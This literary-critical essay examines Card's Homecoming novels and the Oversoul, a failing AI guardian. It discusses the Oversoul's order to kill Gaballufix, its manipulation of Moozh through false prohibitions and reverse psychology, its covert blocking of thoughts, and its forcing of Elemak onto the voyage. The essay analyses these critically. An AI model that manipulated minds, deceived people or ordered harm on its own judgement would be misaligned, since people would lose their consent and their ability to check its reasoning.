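*Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* describes Issib as "passively loyal" to his father and credits Nafai with trying to understand the dreams. This fits Issib's manner better than his actions. He is slow to quarrel, but at the family meeting he argues that even a real voice would not tell them what the Oversoul is, and his studies lead to the discovery. He treats the Oversoul as a problem to work on, and he gains a much better source of information when it starts to cooperate. He later becomes one of the most skilled users of the Index.

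Nafai's anger lasts longer and is more personal, because he has felt the Oversoul going through his private thoughts. He comes to serve it only after he learns that it is failing and what may happen to Harmony if it does. His service therefore depends on a reason he can examine, and he could stop serving if the reason turned out to be bad. Volemak needs less explanation. When Issib points out that the vision has not told them what the Oversoul is, Volemak answers that it guards the world, has told him to help, and will tell him more if it needs him to know.

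This is surprising because Volemak was never very devout. He had listened to priests all his life and thought that if the Oversoul had nothing better to say, there was no point in listening. He prayed mainly to clear his head. He taught his sons to pray because he believed in the old laws, though he didn't much expect anybody to be there. The vision gives him his first strong reason to believe in the Oversoul.

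Similarly, most of the family never believed the Oversoul was a perfect god before learning it was a computer. The men of Basilica tended to think of it as a legend or a filing system, and then learned it was watching them. Nafai's morning ritual required very little of him, and he takes the Oversoul seriously only when it frightens him.

The women have had more contact with the Oversoul. At the family meeting Nafai is amazed to learn what they do at their lake, because he had assumed that their worship was as physical as the men's. Rasa explains that when women go down into the water, they receive other people's memories, which the Oversoul has kept. A few also receive wisdom, and fewer still see the future. Luet is the only living seer Rasa knows of in the city. Rasa herself has watched the missiles fly and the Earth burn, through the eyes of someone who was there. She had told her sons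 about it before, but they thought it was a myth.

Luet tells them that no theory of theirs about a machine will change what she knows. A machine can store memories and show them to people, so the Oversoul's being one fits her experience and even explains the lake rather well. Her faith rests on what the Oversoul does, and learning that it is a machine doesn't change that.

The satire in rehearsal that afternoon makes the same point by accident. An old man who sells love potions, with white hair like Volemak's, sees a column of fire on a desert rock. The girl he is trying to cheat calls it a miracle, and he snaps that it is a vision only he can see. A masked actor playing the Oversoul tells them both that it is a special effect. The actor is Mebbekew, who does not realize the old man represents their father until Nafai tells him. He breaks the old man's mask over his knee, loses his job,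 and then blames Volemak. The line about a special effect is accurate, though, because a machine did produce the fire to get Volemak's attention, and the danger it warned him about was real.

The Oversoul loses some of its authority when people find out what it is. A worshipper can assume that a god is right, but the family have learned that the Oversoul is wearing out, and according to the prologue it doubts its own conclusions. They still have good reason to help it, but less reason to obey it without question. Luet's attitude changes in this way over the course of the novels. At twelve she speaks about the Oversoul to adults with complete certainty. By *Earthfall* she no longer thinks of it as a god and quarrels with it late at night, though she still works for it.

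Nafai, Issib, Volemak and Luet are also the people the Oversoul can reach best. Someone who has heard it can stop worshipping it and still trust it from his own experience. Elemak hears nothing and has only the word of relatives he dislikes.

### Asked or ordered

Volemak says that the Oversoul asked him to help, then immediately says that it ordered him to. He doesn't seem to feel any difference between the two.

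The difference matters to whether Volemak consented. He knows he must warn people, but he doesn't know that the warning comes from a machine, that the machine is breaking down, or that it hopes to get to Earth. Nobody has told him he may refuse. The Oversoul has also interfered with his decision from the start, first by giving him the urge to leave the road and then by making him afraid for his wife and children. He believes his family is about to burn, so he is in no state to weigh a request.

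To his credit, Volemak tells Nafai that he wanted his sons there because they would be sceptical, and he listens to them before he acts. But he has already felt the fire, and he gives their arguments little weight against it.

Luet's case is harder because she never had the chance to consider the Oversoul's offer as a stranger would. It has sent her dreams since she was a child, and the women of the city honour her for them. By the time she learns what it is, she has built her life around it, though she still objects loudly to what it does. Even her gift may not be an accident, since the Oversoul has long been breeding people who can hear it.

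Issib and Nafai come closest to giving real consent. They know that the Oversoul is a computer, that it tampers with people's thoughts and that it needs help. They have also shown that they can defy it, which makes their later agreement to cooperate meaningful. They learned what it was only because they fought it first, since the Oversoul had not offered to explain itself to anyone who still let it distract them.

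Even so, the brothers can't be sure they decided freely. They know about the danger to Harmony mainly because the Oversoul told them, and it controls the records they might check for another account. It has stopped blocking the ideas they fought for, but they can't tell whether it is blocking others. Nafai also hears it inside his head, where its arguments arrive the same way his own thoughts do. If it made a bad argument feel convincing or a good objection feel stupid, he would have great difficulty noticing.

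## The order to kill Gaballufix

Nafai has only recently stopped fighting the Oversoul when it tells him to kill Gaballufix, who shares most of the influence in Basilica with Volemak and Roptat. Gaballufix has plotted to have the other two murdered and to frame Nafai for the crime. His soldiers roam the streets in holographic disguises. He is also connected to Nafai's family, as Elemak's half-brother and the father of Rasa's daughters Sevet and Kokor, who are Nafai's half-sisters.

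Volemak's sons return from the desert for the Index and, as *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* recounts, try to buy it from Gaballufix. When that fails, Nafai finds Gaballufix drunk in the street, and the Oversoul tells Nafai to kill him. Nafai cuts off his head, disguises himself as the dead man and tricks Zdorab into handing over the Index, which is a ball of brass. Zdorab ends up in the desert with the family. The first novel ends soon afterwards, and Nafai has to live with the killing over the next three books.

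### Nephi and Laban

Card took the episode almost whole from the Book of Mormon. In 1 Nephi 4, Nephi returns to Jerusalem to get brass plates engraved with the law of Moses. They belong to Laban, a powerful man who commands fifty others and has already robbed Nephi's family and tried to kill him.

| Verses | Nephi | Nafai |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | Creeps into the city by night with no plan and finds Laban drunk on the ground | Finds Gaballufix drunk in the street |
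| 10 | Feels the Spirit press him to kill, and shrinks from it | Gets the order from a computer, and knows it is one |
| 11–13 | Hears that one man's death is better than a nation's ruin | Has a whole planet to weigh against one man |
| 18–19 | Beheads Laban with Laban's own sword and puts on his clothes | Beheads Gaballufix and puts on his clothes, which have no blood on them |
| 20–27 | Imitates Laban's voice and fools his servant | Wears a holographic costume and fools Zdorab |
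| 24, 38 | Takes the plates | Takes the Index |
| 30–37 | Seizes the servant, Zoram, who swears to stay with the family | Brings Zdorab into the family |

Christopher Smith argues in *Sacred Sci-Fi*, an essay on Card as a Mormon mythmaker, that the Homecoming novels try to make awkward details of the scripture believable. A man wearing the clothes of someone he has just beheaded should attract attention, so Card explains that the street sloped downhill and the blood ran away from the body. A servant should know his master's face, so Card adds the holographic costume. As Smith points out, the costume can't explain the original story, since Nephi had no holograms. It does suit the novel, where Gaballufix's own men have been disguising themselves in a similar way.

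The other changes affect the morality of the killing. Nephi is sure he is listening to the Spirit of a God who cannot be mistaken, whereas Nafai is listening to a machine that is breaking down. Nephi kills to obtain plates that hold a law for his descendants to live by, and they would be just as useful if the Spirit never spoke again. Nafai kills to obtain the Index, which is useless without the Oversoul. The Oversoul has in effect ordered a man's death to recover a piece of its own equipment.

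### The missing step

Nephi first answers the Spirit, "Never at any time have I shed the blood of man." The Spirit tells him again that the Lord has put Laban in his hands, without addressing the objection, and Nephi remembers Laban's crimes. The Spirit then repeats the order and gives its only general reason, that it is "better that one man should perish than that a nation should dwindle" and lose its faith.

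Nephi works out the rest himself. He recalls God's promise that his descendants will prosper if they keep the commandments. They can't keep the law of Moses unless they have it, and the law is on the plates. He concludes that God has delivered Laban to him so that he can get the plates, and he picks up Laban's head by the hair.

Even if every step of this is true, it shows only that Nephi needs the plates, not that he has to kill Laban. Laban was lying drunk on the ground, and Nephi could have taken his clothes, fooled the servant and left the city before Laban sobered up. That would have been risky, but Nephi never says it was impossible.

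The argument is much the same on Harmony. Without help from Earth, the Oversoul will fail, and people will build weapons that can ruin the planet. The family that is to fetch this help needs the Index, and Gaballufix will not give it up. This is a good reason to take the Index from him by a trick, or even by force, but it is a reason to behead him only if nothing less would have worked.

The size of the stakes tends to hide this gap. About five hundred million people live on Harmony. If killing Gaballufix raised the chance of saving them by one in a million, it would save 500 lives on average and take one. It would break even at a chance of one in 500 million. (These odds are an illustration, not Card's.) But the same calculation applies to anybody. It would require Nafai to kill Zdorab if there were the slightest danger of his raising the alarm, and Issib if he were likely to slow the party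 down. Most readers who accept the death of Gaballufix would be appalled by the other two, so they must be relying on something besides the numbers, presumably Gaballufix's guilt.

Eugene England, in *Why Nephi Killed Laban* (1989), points out that the Spirit's reason has an unpleasant precedent in the Gospel of John, where the priest Caiaphas uses almost the same words, that "one man should die for the people", to argue for the death of Jesus. The comparison is more striking because England believed in the Book of Mormon and was a professor of English at Brigham Young University, the church's own university. He draws on the French critic René Girard, who thought that societies in trouble blame one victim for their quarrels, kill him and tell themselves that he deserved it. In Girard's view, the violence then starts again because its real cause is the rivalry among the survivors.

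Gaballufix is a poor scapegoat in one respect, because he really is dangerous, but Girard's prediction fits Basilica rather well. After the killing, Volemak's old steward, Rashgallivak, takes over the dead man's position and his soldiers. He can barely control them, and Hushidh breaks his hold on them. Riots follow, Moozh arrives, and the city eventually falls. The killing did not spare Basilica a war, if that was what the Oversoul hoped.

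### What the Oversoul could know

A human court that tried Gaballufix for plotting murder would have to rely on witnesses, who might lie or misremember. The Oversoul can read minds, so it doesn't have to guess what he intends, and it has been able to watch him all his life. No human who has claimed the right to order a death has had this advantage.

But knowing what Gaballufix intends does not tell the Oversoul what will happen if he lives. It must forecast whether he would wake in time, whom he would send after the brothers and whether the voyage to Earth would still be possible. The Oversoul no longer trusts its forecasts and wants a second opinion, yet it orders his death on its own judgement.

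Believers who defend Nephi put great weight on his certainty. *Religion vs Violence* (2025), a post on the blog Wheat & Tares, quotes a passage from the church's website in which the apostle Dale Renlund concedes that "no simple explanation of this episode is completely satisfactory". Renlund adds in Nephi's defence that he didn't ask or want to kill Laban, that he did it for a future nation and not for himself, and that he was sure the command came from God. The church treats the case as a rare exception to "Thou shalt not kill". England likewise thinks that breaking the commandment is excusable only for someone who knows for certain that God is ordering it.

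Nafai has heard the Oversoul often enough to recognise its voice, though Smith notes that a character in *Earthfall* finds it hard to tell the Oversoul's thoughts from one's own. The same problem arose with Volemak's vision. Nephi believes that God is never wrong, so knowing that God is speaking settles for him whether the order is right. But Nafai could be sure that the Oversoul wants Gaballufix dead and still have every reason to ask whether it has made a mistake.

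Renlund's point about personal benefit is weaker than it looks for both Nephi and Nafai. Laban had tried to kill Nephi, and Gaballufix had planned to kill Nafai's father and blame Nafai for it, so both young men were much safer after the killings. Neither could easily rule out revenge or fear as his own motive, least of all on the spot, though this doesn't show that either acted from them.

The theologian Joseph Spencer objects to defences of this sort on other grounds. In an extract on the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Joseph M. Spencer discusses the various theological and ethical issues*, he complains that they impose a theory on the story before anybody has read it closely. He observes that Nephi has to face the Spirit in Jerusalem more than Laban, who is incapable of anything. Spencer calls the Spirit livelier and "perhaps more dangerous". The remark suits the novel even better, because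 Gaballufix, the villain for most of the book, can't hurt anyone by the time Nafai finds him, and only the Oversoul is still arguing for a death.

### Other ways to get the Index

The Oversoul can deal with dangerous people by making them forget what they were thinking. Rasa believes it can do this to robbers in the desert. Making Gaballufix forget that he owned the Index, or forget to look for the thieves, would have been neater than having him killed.

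The Oversoul probably couldn't stop Gaballufix by blocking his thoughts. His plans for a foreign war and his order for wagons show that the blocks no longer worked on him, though they had stopped troublemakers without bloodshed for millions of generations. That failure is a stronger defence of the order to kill him than the large numbers are.

The option of waiting for Gaballufix to die is harder to dismiss. The Oversoul estimated that weapons capable of destroying Harmony were centuries away, and Gaballufix had perhaps a few decades to live, so a machine forty million years old could have outlasted him. But it couldn't quickly replace Volemak's family. It had spent a long time breeding people who could hear it well, it had few of them, and Gaballufix wanted Volemak dead. If the Oversoul had lost Volemak and his sons, it might have needed many more generations to produce another such family,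 while its satellites kept falling.

That explains the hurry but not the beheading. The brothers had already got out of the city once, and Volemak was safe in the desert. With Gaballufix unconscious, they might have had the rest of the night to get away.

### May a guardian order a death?

The Oversoul's overriding command was to protect Harmony as a whole, and this presumably took priority over Gaballufix's life. The founders did not build it to prevent killing as such, so a single death, even one it caused, was never against its rules.

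One reason to worry about the command is that the founders apparently gave the Oversoul a purpose without listing things it must never do to achieve it. Nobody could have noticed the omission while the Oversoul was only making people forget about wagons.

The best case for the order rests on the defence of other people rather than on numbers. Gaballufix had two murders planned, and because he had his own soldiers, it is hard to see who in Basilica would have arrested him. He had refused to sell the Index, and the Oversoul, the only witness who knew his mind for certain, had concluded that he would not stop. A city with a working court and a police force stronger than his soldiers would have been right to use them. Nafai had neither, and if he had walked past, he would have left alive a man who had already decided to kill his father.

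But the Oversoul was both witness and judge, it wanted the Index for itself, and it chose an executioner who could not check its evidence. Charles Swift, who teaches religion at Brigham Young University, quotes a similar worry about Nephi in *The Lord slayeth the wicked*: few of us would want to live where citizens may kill a drunk, however guilty, because they feel that God requires it. The worry is stronger on Harmony in one way, because the voice is real and half the city claims some acquaintance with it. Another killer could tell the same story as Nafai, and nobody could disprove it without asking the Oversoul through the Index, which Nafai has just taken.

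England mentions a case in which this happened on Earth. The Laffertys, members of a fundamentalist Mormon sect, cited the killing of Laban in court to defend the murder of their sister-in-law and her baby. Neither victim was a threat to anybody, so the Laffertys couldn't appeal to the defence of others, only to their obedience to a voice. The case for Nafai therefore shouldn't depend on the voice. If Gaballufix was an immediate danger and there was no other way to stop him, Nafai would have been justified without any order. Otherwise, the order doesn't help. In the novels, Gaballufix is drunk that night and the family is out of reach, so the danger looks serious but not immediate, and the objection is stronger than the defence.

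### Who carries the guilt

Nafai never really forgives himself for killing Gaballufix. He agonises over it for years, long after he has every outward reason to believe that the Oversoul was right about him and the journey.

England finds less obvious traces of something similar in Nephi. Nephi wrote his account some thirty years after the event, yet he lingers over the gold hilt and fine steel of Laban's sword, and over taking Laban by the hair. In a later psalm, he asks himself why he is angry because of his enemy, though England admits that the enemy could be one of Nephi's brothers. England also considers that Nephi may have been wrong, and may have talked himself into believing that God must have ordered the killing. He prefers to think that God was testing Nephi as he tested Abraham, who in the end did not have to kill his son, and that the test was meant to teach Nephi what such obedience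 does to a person.

Card brings this remorse into the open, which is probably his most important change. According to Smith, many of Card's stories center on a "moral sacrifice", in which the hero gives up his innocence for the good of others and has to bear the guilt. The hero of *Ender's Game* is a child whose teachers trick him into wiping out an alien species, and he blames himself for the rest of his life. Nafai has less of an excuse than Ender, because he has been treated more honestly and knows that the man in front of him is real and will die.

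It is less obvious why the Oversoul should escape blame. Anyone who orders a killing shares responsibility for it, and the killer's guilt doesn't reduce theirs. Smith claims that the Oversoul limits itself so that it never interferes with human freedom or moral responsibility. If he is right, Nafai is responsible for freely choosing to kill, and the Oversoul is responsible for asking him to. If he is wrong, and the Oversoul somehow made the decision for Nafai, nearly all the guilt belongs to the Oversoul. The Oversoul bears some guilt in either case, but in the novels Nafai is the one who loses sleep over the killing.

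### Whether Nafai and Zdorab consented

Nafai knew what the Oversoul was asking. Unlike most people on Harmony, he also knew what the Oversoul was and why it wanted the Index. But he didn't know whether the killing was necessary, and for that he had to rely on the Oversoul, which wanted Gaballufix dead.

Nafai could probably have refused. He has defied the Oversoul before without coming to harm, and when Nephi first refuses, he is only given the order again. But Nafai is fourteen by Basilica's count, and he has been sent back for something his father says the family must have. Refusing would have meant explaining to his father and brothers why they had to go without it. Few people his age would refuse under that kind of pressure.

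It is harder to judge whether the Oversoul interfered with Nafai's thinking, because it was speaking inside his head at the time. His reluctance is some evidence that it did not. The Oversoul can make a man lose interest in wagons, so it might have been able to suppress a boy's scruples, but it left Nafai's scruples intact, and his remorse afterwards. It may have lacked the strength or skill to remove them, but Nafai appears to have felt the full weight of what he was doing and done it anyway. His consent was real, though he trusted the Oversoul's judgment more than the Oversoul did.

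Zdorab's case is much simpler at first. He hands over the Index thinking he is obeying Gaballufix, so he hasn't agreed to anything. The Oversoul doesn't need to influence his mind, because the costume is enough to deceive him.

Zoram may have had little choice about joining the family, although the church's chapter heading says that he "chooses to join Lehi's family". In the verses, Zoram sees that the man beside him isn't Laban and tries to run, and Nephi, who is large and strong, grabs him. Nephi swears to spare his life if he will listen, and promises that he will be a free man if he comes to the desert. Zoram takes courage and gives his oath. Nephi then explains that they wanted it because a servant who went home could have set pursuers on them. The offer is generous to a servant, and Nephi seems to mean it, but Zoram accepts it while held by a man who has just killed his master.

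Like Zoram, Zdorab could not safely have gone home. Even if the family had let him go, he would have had to explain to Gaballufix's soldiers why he had given his master's treasure to his master's killer. The Oversoul may have wanted Zdorab as well as the archive. Hushidh believes that it chose everyone in the travelling party for their sensitivity to it, though this may not include him.

Zdorab also did not know what he was joining. The colony turned out to need children from every couple, and he is gay. In *The Ships of Earth* he marries Shedemei and has children with her out of duty to the community. Smith, who describes the marriage without naming him, reports that fatherhood brings him profound joy. Zdorab later becomes the family's best user of the Index, so he benefits from the journey in some ways, and perhaps he would have agreed to it if somebody had asked him openly.

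## Moozh and Elemak, who resist

General Moozh and Elemak both resist going to Earth, but the Oversoul gets what it needs from them. Nafai openly invites Moozh, as nobody did with Zdorab, and Moozh declines. Elemak refuses for years and more than once tries to settle the matter by killing his brother Nafai.

### A general with two gods

Moozh comes from a people whom the Gorayni conquered and destroyed. According to *Book 16* (2010), a reader's review of *The Call of Earth*, he serves the Gorayni while he waits for a chance to bring down their empire and its ruler, the Imperator, who claims to be God in human form.

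The novel opens with Moozh's nightmare, which Worlds Without End prints in its extract. A man stands in a clearing while furry flying creatures, much larger than bats, swoop down and touch him. Metre-long rats swarm out of the ground and touch him too. Then thousands of people come to kiss his hands and feet, and they also kiss the creature perched on his shoulder and the rat clinging to his leg. Moozh's closest friend, General Plodorodnuy, or Plod, says the man must be the Imperator, and that Moozh's horror may be a sign of evil in his heart.

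Moozh doubts it. He knows that the Imperator, who fancies himself a great hunter, hunts only in parks where the animals are tame and the predators have learned to look fierce but never strike. Moozh hides his doubts and wastes several hours at the intercessor's tent, because the Imperator hears about impious officers and has some of them killed. He is right to be cautious, since Plod turns out to be the Imperator's spy.

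Moozh has therefore had years of practice kneeling to a god he means to destroy. He can deceive the Imperator, who has to rely on priests and informers, but not the Oversoul, which reads minds.

Accounts of the novel disagree about whether Moozh believes in a god. Little, Brown, the series' British publisher, says he does not believe in any gods, while Worthy of Note Reviews' *Orson Scott Card* (2011), another reader's account, says he hates the Oversoul. Little, Brown is right that Moozh doesn't believe in the Imperator, whose divinity he privately finds absurd. But he also feels something interfering with his thoughts, believes it is God, and sets out to defy it. He is partly right, since the Gorayni worship the Oversoul under that name, as *Book 16* explains, but he doesn't know that it is a machine.

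### Doing the opposite

The Oversoul's blocking works on most people because losing a thought feels ordinary. Moozh is sensitive enough to notice when he is turning stupid. He takes the feeling as a sign that God wants him to give up an idea, so he pursues it.

Luet had taught Volemak to take the same feeling as a correction. Both men take it as a sign of what the Oversoul wants, but Volemak obeys and Moozh rebels.

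Eventually the Oversoul catches on. It starts pushing Moozh to forget the things that it wants him to do, and he does them.

A simple probability example, which isn't Card's, shows why this works. Suppose Moozh does the opposite of what he feels pushed to do with probability *d*. If the Oversoul wants him to march, it can push him towards marching, which succeeds with probability 1 − *d*, or away from it, which succeeds with probability *d*. It will pick whichever is more likely to succeed. It can therefore steer a perfectly pious man (*d* = 0) or a perfect rebel (*d* = 1) every time, and a general who rebels nine times out of ten does what it wants nine times out of ten. Its push is useless only when *d* is one half, because then Moozh is equally likely to march whichever way it pushes.

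So he should have ignored the pressure and judged each plan on its merits. This is difficult because the pressure makes him forget the plan. He has to fight to remember it, and after that struggle he is unlikely to ask whether it was a good one. Finding out about the trick wouldn't restore his old method either. He would know that some of the bans were meant to provoke him, but they would feel the same to him as the real ones.

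### How Moozh takes Basilica

According to the synopsis on Worlds Without End, Moozh has risen to challenge the Oversoul's bans and has won control of "an army using forbidden technology". The synopsis doesn't name the technology or make clear whether Moozh used it to gain control or his soldiers use it, but in either case the Oversoul has failed to keep it from him.

Moozh takes Basilica largely through deceit and timing. Smelost, a guard from the city, comes to his camp to ask for Gorayni help. Moozh has the spy Plod killed, and Smelost, who has come to believe in Moozh's strategy, agrees to take the blame and die for it. Smelost shouts "For Gaballufix! Death to the Imperator!", which gives the Gorayni a reason to move against Gaballufix's party. Moozh crosses the desert with a thousand soldiers and arrives during the riots that began after Hushidh broke Rashgallivak's hold on his men.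 He helps the city guard restore order and gradually takes control.

The conquest helps Nafai's plan to get his family into the desert, although Kirkus Reviews observes that it apparently ruins it. Volemak's sons have come back to find wives, and Moozh puts them under house arrest with Rasa and the young women of her household. There Elemak marries Eiadh, Mebbekew marries Dol, a former child actress, and Nafai marries Luet.

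Moozh then offers to let Nafai govern Basilica under him. Nafai refuses and urges him to join the expedition to Earth. The invitation is fair by the standards of the series, since Nafai tells him where the family is going and whom it serves, and doesn't threaten him. Moozh declines and never goes to Earth.

Next Moozh plans to marry Hushidh. At the ceremony her mother, a holy woman called Thirsty, reveals that he is the father of both Hushidh and Luet. The Oversoul had ordered her to return to the city and reveal this. Kirkus Reviews writes that he can no longer deny that he has always served the Oversoul, "willingly or not". He gives up the marriage, and his men escort the family out of Basilica with the women and the supplies for the camp.

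Moozh's greatest service to the Oversoul was fathering Luet and Hushidh, two of its best listeners. Both were already Rasa's pupils in the first novel, so he had done this years before he marched on the city. He could resist the Oversoul only when he noticed its influence, and nobody had told him that the children existed.

Thirsty hears the Oversoul clearly and obeys every order, but she rages at how unfair it is. After she leaves her daughters with Rasa, the Oversoul lets her alone long enough to marry and raise another family, then sends for her again.

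Smith argues that Card's novels require humanity to choose its destiny "without coercion or external manipulation of any kind". Moozh's story is hard to reconcile with this requirement. He chooses every step himself, so he is responsible for the murder of Plod and the occupation of a city. But the Oversoul manipulates him by giving him false information about what his god forbids, because it knows how he will react.

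Moozh at least goes on to conquer the Gorayni, as he had wanted from the beginning. The Oversoul's plan matched his own for a long time, so the Oversoul rarely had to make him act against his wishes. He might even have agreed to some of the plan, but the Oversoul never asked him.

### Elemak's dream

Elemak never hears the Oversoul's voice, so it can't argue with him as it does with Luet, or bait him as it does Moozh. But early in *The Call of Earth* it sends him a dream in which his father's sons return to Basilica for wives, and the brothers act on it.

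In the Book of Mormon, God tells Lehi that his sons need wives, and they go back to Jerusalem to fetch the daughters of a man named Ishmael. Card gives the message instead to Elemak, who corresponds to Lehi's eldest and most rebellious son, Laman, so for once Elemak doesn't have to trust someone else's vision.

The dream is weak proof, though, because it predicts something the brothers then do because of it. Issib, who had been sceptical of his father's vision, could easily have explained why a young man in a camp without women dreamed about wives. Laman looks worse in the scripture, because an angel appears to him and he is complaining again within a few verses.

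The dream also suits both the Oversoul, which needs couples, and Elemak, who gets Eiadh. He admits to himself that he wanted her partly because his "snotty little brother" did. But the Oversoul doesn't give him the kind of explanation that Nafai and Issib got when they resisted it.

### The law of the desert

By the third night out of Basilica, Elemak is the real leader of the caravan. In the Barnes & Noble extract, he tells Rasa that half the party would like to turn back, and that he may be one of them. He says he would go home before seeing his father if he wanted to, and may still go afterwards. Rasa answers that they cannot go back, and that neither he nor Nafai has been cleared over the death of Gaballufix.

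Rasa wants Elemak to support lifelong marriage. She knows he is afraid of losing Eiadh and uses that fear without shame, asking whom Eiadh will marry when their contract runs out. He asks in return whether the new law is important enough to kill for.

Elemak's reasoning is grim and careful. A caravan can't imprison anyone, because nobody has time to stand guard, and a man who has been flogged slows everyone down. A fine works no better. Taking something the offender needs, such as his shoes or his camel, has the same effect as a flogging, and taking something he merely treasures makes an enemy who goes on travelling with them. The only punishments left are shame and, when shame fails, death. Elemak adds that only the woman should die for adultery, since the party can spare women more easily than men.

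When Rasa protests, Elemak explains that the leader ties the condemned man up without water, so that animals will reach him before bandits can question him. Card seems to have taken this from 1 Nephi 7, where Laman and his allies bind Nephi with cords and plan to leave him for the wild beasts.

Elemak walks away almost laughing, because he has seen how to use her law. Eiadh admires Nafai for killing Gaballufix and for refusing Moozh's offer. Elemak expects Nafai to go after Eiadh and break the law, which will let Elemak kill him "for the good of all". He notes with satisfaction that Nafai used the same excuse for killing Gaballufix.

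Elemak's plan is nasty, but he is right that the Oversoul has taught this family that one man's death can be worth it for the sake of the rest, and he sees no reason why only Nafai should get to say so. He also reminds himself that the man he killed was a bandit charging his caravan, "not a drunkard lying in the street, either". By ordinary standards of self-defence, Elemak's killing was better justified than Nafai's.

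### How the others stop him

Elemak attacks Nafai during the journey, and Eiadh's plea saves Nafai. Smith traces the scene to 1 Nephi 7, where a daughter of Ishmael begs for Nephi's life. Readers often assume she later became Nephi's wife. Card thought Laman would sooner have listened to the wohe was going to marry himself, so he gave the plea to Eiadh in the novel.

Laman's party in that chapter want to go back to Jerusalem, just as Elemak, Mebbekew and Obring, the husband of Rasa's daughter Kokor, want to go back to Basilica. Nephi tells them that they will die there but leaves the decision to them, saying, "if ye have choice, go up to the land". Rasa, relying on the same prophecy, refused her travellers that choice.

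The next crisis comes when food runs short. As Smith tells it, Volemak's faith and his claim to lead both falter. Nafai could have taken over, but he asks his father where to hunt, which restores Volemak's authority and keeps the peace between the brothers. This is the most attractive method anyone uses against Elemak, because it gives him a leader he can follow without humiliation.

After Nafai finds the starships, the Oversoul gives him the cloak of the starmaster, and he has to prepare a ship for launch while, according to Kirkus Reviews, dealing with a murderous threat. The cloak plays a similar role to the power God gives Nephi in 1 Nephi 17, when his brothers try to throw him into the sea and he shocks them by stretching out his hand. In Macmillan's extract from *Earthfall*, Luet reflects that Elemak and Mebbekew have been fairly cooperative since Nafai got the cloak, although everyone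 knows they hate the idea of the voyage.

The Oversoul doesn't trust this calm. It wants Nafai and Luet to secretly stay awake for ten years of the voyage with a dozen of the older children and train them while the other adults sleep. Elemak would wake to find his own children still small and his brother's side strengthened by young adults. Luet refuses twice, saying that the other parents would never forgive the theft of their children's childhoods and that the plan would cause the split it is meant to prevent.

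The Oversoul doesn't punish her for refusing, but it keeps arguing with her late into the night, and she suspects that it means to work through her daughter instead. Nafai's side still ends up planning to wake early. If the Oversoul's most faithful servant can only delay the plan, Elemak has little chance of being heard.

### Elemak's grievances

Elemak has a better case than his behaviour suggests. He never agreed to go to Earth. According to the jacket copy reproduced on the book database Risingshadow, he and several others "have been forced along against their will" and can't return on pain of death. Rasa blames Elemak's own decisions, and some of them were certainly bad, but making bad decisions about other things isn't agreeing to the journey. Moozh, though he was the Oversoul's most determined opponent, enforced its plan by putting Elemak on the road.

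Elemak is the eldest and has led caravans for years, and Shedemei thinks he is the only one with the skill to survive in the desert. Even Hushidh, who sides against him, calls him the natural leader and thinks that Nafai rules only because the Oversoul "had Nafai on her side". She adds that Nafai isn't always sure what to do with his authority. The Oversoul chose Nafai largely because he could hear it and would do what it asked. Those are sensible reasons to choose him as a servant, but Elemak can fairly object that they are poor reasons to make him chief over other people.

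The Oversoul's defenders can argue that Elemak may be the wrong person to give power over fifteen others, even if he is the best guide in the desert. Rasa notices that nobody works when he isn't around, because he has taught them only to depend on him. He was also planning his brother's murder three days into the journey.

Elemak's strongest complaint is that almost everything he knows about the danger to Basilica and Harmony comes from his father, who leads the expedition, from Nafai, who will lead it next, and from their wives. If he doubts them, he can consult the Index, but the Oversoul is what answers. Basilica is still standing during the desert quarrel, so he hasn't seen the warning come true. When he tells Rasa that she and the others have chosen this life for the rest of them, she cuts in to say that the Oversoul chose it, which to him is much the same thing.

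This complaint weakens as the journey goes on. At Vusadka, Elemak can touch a starship and watch his brother's wounds close. After that, he can't reasonably say that his relatives made it all up, though he can still say that he doesn't want to go.

### Whether refusal was possible

Moozh can refuse to travel to Earth, but he has no way to avoid being useful because he doesn't know when he is. Elemak, by contrast, knows what the others want from him and refuses, but they take him along anyway.

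The Oversoul seems to treat the two men differently because it can reach Moozh's mind much better than Elemak's. It steers Moozh from inside, while with Elemak it depends on other people and, in the end, on the cloak. This is rougher, but Elemak ends up knowing that he has lost and whom to blame, whereas Moozh mistook the Oversoul's successes for his own victories over God.

Elemak had one real chance to leave, in the first days out of Basilica. He was better able than anyone to cross the desert alone, and he said himself that he could go if he liked. He stayed for his father and presumably for Eiadh, and he might also have faced a charge over Gaballufix's death if he had returned to the city. He lost that chance over years of travelling and eight years in Dostatok. When the ship was nearly ready, Hushidh thought they would go "because the Oversoul had chosen them to go", and she didn't mention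 an alternative for those who would rather stay.

A defender of the Oversoul could reply that other people's lives depended on stopping Elemak. This is plainly true of his attempts to kill Nafai. Anyone could rightly have used force to prevent those, with or without a computer's approval, so Elemak can't complain that the cloak frightened him out of murder.

The reply also has some force in the desert. Elemak was the only person in the party who could fight off robbers or find the way, and he had accepted command. If he had ridden home on the third night, the other twelve people in the caravan might have died. A guide who takes on travellers has a duty to get them somewhere safe, even if he regrets the job. But that duty would justify holding him only until they reached his father's camp, or at most until they had settled somewhere.

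Rasa makes the larger claim that the colony can't succeed without the people who want to leave. If Elemak, Mebbekew and Obring had gone home with their wives, five of the eight couples would have remained. A group of *N* unrelated founders loses roughly 1/(2*N*) of the genetic variety of the population it came from, which is about 3% for sixteen people and 5% for ten. Several of these travellers are close relatives, so the true losses would be higher in both cases. A smaller colony would also have fewer workers and continue to lose variety faster. Their departure would have made the colony riskier, but hardly impossible.

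By the launch, protecting other people's lives is at its weakest as a reason to make Elemak come. His skills are with camels and caravans, and nobody needs them on a starship. Harmony's final war was still centuries away, so he could have stayed behind and died of old age long before it. He might have tried to wreck the ship, and Nafai would then have been right to guard it until it left. Elemak's wife and children would have faced a painful choice, but taking him aboard makes that choice for them too. Leaving him on Harmony with anyone who wanted to stay would have honoured his refusal and removed the main threat to Nafai's life. Instead the others take him to Earth, where his quarrel with Nafai continues after both men are dead.

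## The hidden starships and the need for human help

The Oversoul can reach into the minds of a whole planet and make people forget a wagon. It has no hands, though, so in the forty million years it guarded the wrecked starships, it could not have moved a part from one to another. Elemak's relatives used those wrecks to build the ship on which he leaves Harmony.

### What the Oversoul cannot do for itself

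According to Kirkus Reviews, the site has six starships, hulks that only partly work. In Macmillan's extract from *Earthfall*, adults and children hurry between them, salvaging working parts to make one ship that can fly. Nafai and Issib work on the life-support computer, which must keep the travellers alive while they are frozen. Luet thinks about the needles and a hundred years of sleep, and wonders how anybody knows that the travellers won't die.

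The cold and the chemicals that preserve the sleeping travellers could severely harm an embryo, so nobody may be pregnant at the launch. The family arranges the schedule around the birth of Hushidh's sixth child.

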